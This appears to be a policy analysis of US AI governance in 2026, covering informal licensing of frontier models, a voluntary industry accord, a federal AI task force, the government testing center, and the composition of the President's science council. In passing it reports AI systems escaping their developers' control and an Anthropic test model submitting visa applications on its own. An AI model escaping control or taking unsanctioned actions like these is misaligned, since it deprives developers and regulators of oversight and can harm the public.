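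OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that it was voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also suspects favoritism, noting that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but Conner concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about licensing on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement.

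Much of the criticism was about the lack of rules. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed it on a failure to hire experts while officials were dismissing the risks. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry even wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, the same argument the administration makes against regulation.

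The voluntary framework has not made the rules clearer to outsiders. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article whose full title refers to a "de facto" licensing system. When Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout supported voluntary review in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warned that classified benchmarks could turn it into gatekeeping that favors established companies.

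### The Accord and the task force

Reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control increased the pressure in September. Trump first suggested that the Justice Department would watch the AI industry closely, then settled on an agreement with the industry. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

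The companies committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier AI development. The Accord also encourages them to meet regularly and set safety standards together. Trump has called it "morally binding", and it carries no legal penalty. LawAI has argued that voluntary company reports are not enough and that the government needs mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate.

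On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to advise on AI risk and carry out the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who became director of the Office of Personnel Management in 2025. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Vance, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, by then the former AI czar, among the members.

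The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. It did agree to ask PCAST for a report on AI risk.

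Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They cited no new legal duty to report, but after June companies had reason to take the warning seriously.

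Nguyen expects the companies to form a self-regulatory organization, a body through which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Clayton oversaw as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But that authority has thousands of members and an independent board, and Nguyen argues that nobody will trust six AI companies to define safety and judge their own compliance.

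The Accord's commitments are voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Independent evaluations could still give the government and the public better evidence than a company's own assurances, depending on what evaluators may examine and how much they can publish.

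### The federal testing center

The government already had a small body for testing models. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has depended on companies' cooperation throughout.

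The center's position has weakened as the administration's interest in testing has grown. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and NIST, the center's parent agency, has a consulting role. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

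The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information had reported that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center.

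Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center already answered to a member of Trump's cabinet, so the new reporting line may matter less than the fact that the center no longer publishes its test results. Published results let outside researchers check the center's work and notice if politics has affected it, and without them the public will find it hard to trust even an honest evaluation.

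### Reversal or continuation

Observers disagree about whether the 2026 measures reversed the Action Plan or carried out its national security provisions. The early case for continuity was strong. CSIS read the June order as continuing the light-touch policy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also rejected the idea of a reversal, although it said the new benchmark could later support a mandatory system. But both pieces were about the order, and NYU's came out eight days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. In July, the Congressional Research Service still described the order's approach as broadly voluntary and treated the Anthropic action as a separate matter.

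The order and the Accord fit the plan, which called for testing frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The export controls fit it much less well, because the plan's export restrictions were meant to keep technology from rivals, and its testing proposals did not include stopping an American company from releasing a model to Americans. Whitford and Dress (2026) write in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on security looks prescient, but that the White House has "veered" from the plan in how it responds.

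Conner's phrase "de facto licensing" describes June and early July 2026 well, when Anthropic and OpenAI both needed the government's agreement before they could offer their newest models widely. Whether it fits the months since is harder to judge because the framework is secret. An ordinary licensing system would also publish its criteria and allow appeals. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". Companies planning a release could find these interventions harder to deal with than a written rule. Even the Biden order gave the government no power to withdraw a model from the public.

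## The council: its members, its powers and its part in AI policy

PCAST had no visible part in the administration's AI policy until October 2026. Trump re-established it on January 23, 2025, the day he ordered the Action Plan, but appointed no outside members for fourteen months. Meanwhile, its co-chairs, Kratsios and Sacks, were among the most influential people in AI policy, so it is easy to credit the council with work they did in other jobs.

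### What the council can do

Executive Order 14177, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), caps the council at 24 members. Its co-chairs are the president's assistant for science and technology, Kratsios, and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, then Sacks, who both hold seats because of their White House posts. Kratsios can add the government's chief technology officer because he also directs OSTP. The president appoints the other members from outside the federal government. Members get travel expenses but no pay, and the Energy Department provides funding and administrative support.

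The council's powers are modest compared with its stated purpose, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the launch, was to "spearhead American innovation and competitiveness". It advises the president on science, technology, education and innovation, and it must "meet regularly" and answer requests from the president or the co-chairs. It also fills two advisory roles that Congress created for computing and nanotechnology research. Agencies must give it scientific and technical information when the co-chairs ask, as far as the law allows, but it has no power to demand documents from a company. The co-chairs can request security clearances for members who need to see classified material.

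The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most panels of outsiders that advise the executive branch. These panels must generally announce their meetings in advance, hold them in public unless there is a legal reason to close them, keep minutes and have a balanced membership. Trump's order leaves open whether the act covers PCAST, assigning duties under it only insofar as it "may apply". But according to the Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), Trump later cited the act when he extended the council's life, so there is little reason to think the council is exempt.

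The public may not see much of the council's work. Subcommittees that report only to the full council do most of it, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, and they generally do not have to meet in public. Staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center in Washington, largely prepare the reports.

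Biden's council had much the same role. In April 2024 it produced a report on AI in scientific research and discussed the subject at a livestreamed meeting. In the minutes from PCAST (2024), Terence Tao, a mathematician and council member, describes how materials scientists had used AI to predict millions of new, stable materials. Making and testing a material is expensive, so a shorter list of candidates could save a lot of time and money in the search for a better battery, for example. The council met in public again a month later, according to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024).

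The April report treated AI as a tool for researchers and did not try to design a system for regulating AI companies. The council also worked on other subjects. *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)*, a page on former member Eric Horvitz's website, lists council reports on subjects including semiconductors, biomanufacturing, wildfires, extreme weather and the public health workforce.

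### The council and the Action Plan

Trump named the council's outside members eight months after the White House published the Action Plan, so they had no part in it. Kratsios and Sacks helped produce the plan, but in their White House posts rather than as the council's co-chairs. Calling the plan PCAST's work would be misleading, because such a council is meant to bring in advice from outside the government, and in July 2025 it had no outside members.

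The one direct link between the two documents is the quotation from Trump that opens the Action Plan, which comes from the Federal Register text of the order that created the council. In it, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the same section of the order, he complains of "ideological dogmas" in science that put group identity above individual achievement, which resembles the plan's later demand for chatbots free of ideological bias. The council itself is not known to have advised on the plan's contents.

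### The members

On March 25, 2026, Trump appointed 13 people to the council, listed in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*. Seven come from large computing companies: Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, which both design AI chips; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google; Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle; and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist, Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and now runs a neurotechnology start-up, and David Friedberg used to run an agricultural technology company. John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics.

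Martinis is the council's only university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Scientific American leaves out the chair and counts seven of 13. For Biden's council, again without the chairs, it counts 19 academic researchers among 28 members.

At least nine of the new members are billionaires, and the magazine puts the combined wealth of the corporate chiefs at more than $900 billion. Goldman (2026) notes in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Catz and Su are the only women, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and anyone from Microsoft are absent. Nobody from Anthropic is on the list either. Only Su and Dell had served before, Su under Biden and Dell under George W. Bush.

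The White House promised more members "in the near future", but as of early December 2026 there is no public record of another appointment or a departure. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that Trump could name up to 11 more people. Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) gives nine vacancies, which fits the order better because the co-chairs count toward the limit of 24.

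### Whether Sacks is still the AI czar

Reports from the week of the appointments conflict on whether Sacks kept his White House post. In Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, an unnamed senior adviser said he would, and that he "will always be" Trump's "crypto and AI czar". But on March 26 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, and Reuters reported that he was stepping down as czar. An administration official confirmed this to Mitchell (2026) for *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.

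Special government employees can keep their private jobs while they work for the government, but only for up to 130 days. Sacks had by then been in the post for more than a year, but Mitchell explains that he had not served the days consecutively. A Verge report, reposted by the Institute for Family Studies as *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), treats the end of his special status as also ending his job as Special Advisor.

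The evidence that Sacks left the post of AI czar is much stronger than the evidence that he stayed. The adviser's remark sounds more like a compliment than a job description, and Fox Business later dropped the claim. In June, its article *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) called him the former czar. In October, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) gave the title to Clayton, who leads the task force. Sacks still kept much of his influence. He sits on the task force, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

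Sacks's departure as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto leaves an oddity in the council's legal basis, because Executive Order 14177 gives the co-chair's seat to whoever holds that post. The order allows outside members to become vice chairs but does not provide for one to become co-chair. The Federal Register's notes on the order list an extension but no amendment. Trump could fix this with a one-sentence order, and may already have dealt with it in a way the White House has not published.

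If Trump appoints a new Special Advisor, that person would be entitled to the seat. Journalists call Clayton the AI czar, but that is not a legal office and does not entitle him to the seat. The irregularity probably matters little in practice, because the president can take advice from anyone and nobody can go to court to enforce the order.

### Conflicts of interest and missing expertise

Journalists raised concerns about conflicts of interest before Trump took office. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in Musk's company xAI. It warned that Trump's wealthy advisers could in theory steer government contracts to their own companies or push for action against competitors such as OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, alleges in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Sacks has steered AI policy to the industry's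 benefit while holding extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency.

Several of the new members have much more at stake than Sacks. Huang's company wants to sell chips to China, Zuckerberg's develops AI models, Ellison's builds data centers and DeWitte's hopes to power them. Nearly every major topic in the Action Plan seems to affect some member's business. The members are often competitors, so they may check one another on questions such as which company's products the government should buy. But they share an interest in light regulation and plentiful electricity. Some also have political ties to the president. *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, a *Science* magazine article reposted by SEJ, counts several of his biggest supporters in the technology industry among the members.

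Other critics worry more about who is missing. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh quoted by Scientific American, complained that the council has "not a single biologist" and said this leaves the country unprepared for an age of biotechnology. The American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) contrasts the council's narrow range of fields with the range on earlier councils. The order calls for "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation".

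The best defense of the appointments is that the appointees build the technology and know what it can and cannot do. Much of the practical knowledge about training and running large AI models is inside companies, and a council of professors would have to ask for it. Some members also have scientific credentials. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as academy members. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding, both in science and technology".

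Sacks, quoted in NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*, said all 13 members are among the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology. Evans was not surprised by the selection, saying a council's membership usually reflects the president's priorities, which in this case are AI, quantum computing and fusion.

This is a good argument for having industry on the council, but a weaker one for choosing chief executives. Taylor found that the people earlier presidents appointed from companies were usually chief technology officers or heads of research, and that only two of the seven industry members in Trump's first term were chief executives. Nvidia's representative on Biden's council was its chief scientist, William Dally, while its representative on Trump's is Huang, its chief executive. A chief executive can put a company's staff to work on a question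 and is more likely to get the president's attention, but usually knows less about the technical details and has a more direct duty to shareholders.

### No public record of meetings or reports

The council existed formally but did little in its first year. On February 19, 2026, a group of Members of Congress (2026) wrote to Kratsios and Sacks that they could find no recent public record of its progress or membership. The newest council materials on OSTP's website dated from 2021, and the administration's review of its 2025 science and technology achievements did not mention the council. Most of the letter was about proposed cuts to federal research, but the lawmakers also requested a formal report on the council's plans. Trump appointed the council's 13 members five weeks later, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted him to do so.

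The White House said in March that details of the first meeting would follow. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a meeting, a meeting notice or a report from the council. The lack of a notice is the strongest sign that the council has not met, because the advisory committee law normally requires one even for a closed meeting. It does not rule out work by subcommittees or private conversations between members and officials. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), the council's official page, was still online in late October. A report on renewing American scientific discovery, a natural subject for the council, came out in July, but the White House attributed it to the director of OSTP.

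Biden's council also started slowly. Biden took eight months to name its members, and the earliest document on Horvitz's list is a letter about semiconductor research from August 2022, almost a year later. Eight months without a report is therefore not unusual for a new council. The lack of meetings is harder to excuse, because Trump's order requires his council to meet regularly.

### The report on AI risk

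The report on AI risk that the task force requested in October gives the council something specific to do. It is to cover three areas, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning technology with both legitimate and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

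The last of these most naturally covers whether developers can keep a model within the limits they set, and who is responsible if they fail. This is a considerable change of subject from March, when the White House said the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for American workers.

The council formally takes requests from the president and its co-chairs, and the order does not mention a task force. But Sacks belongs to both the council and the task force, so he should easily be able to make the request as co-chair.

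The council's members should have plenty to contribute on cybersecurity, because their companies run much of the computing infrastructure that attackers target. The lack of a biologist is a practical problem for its work on biosecurity, but the council can set up technical advisory groups and could use one to bring in the missing experts. Accountability is the most awkward area, since Meta, Nvidia and Google are parties to the Accord and their leaders or founders would help recommend how the government should hold such companies responsible.

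Access to classified information could cause a similar difficulty. A serious report on cyber risk might need to use the government's classified tests of advanced models. The co-chairs can seek clearances for members, but some of them would then read the government's assessments of their competitors' products.

Sacks has also taken a strong public position on the question the report is supposed to answer. In September he told CBS News that it is up to developers to make sure their AI is safe, and said of fears about the technology, "I think this is becoming a panic." His skepticism doesn't disqualify him, and it may lead him to insist on better evidence. But outsiders would have good reason to doubt a reassuring report from this council unless it published its evidence. If the council concluded instead that the risks were serious, the administration would find it hard to dismiss its members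 as alarmists or enemies of the industry.

The council's original two-year term would have ended on January 23, 2027, 20 days before the task force's 120 days run out on February 12. The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), Executive Order 14354 of September 29, 2025, extends PCAST and other committees until September 30, 2027. It was a routine renewal that also covered the Committee for the Preservation of the White House, and Trump signed it almost six months before the council had any outside members. The council therefore has time to finish the report even if it misses the task force's deadline, but a report delivered after February 12 would come too late to inform the task force's findings.
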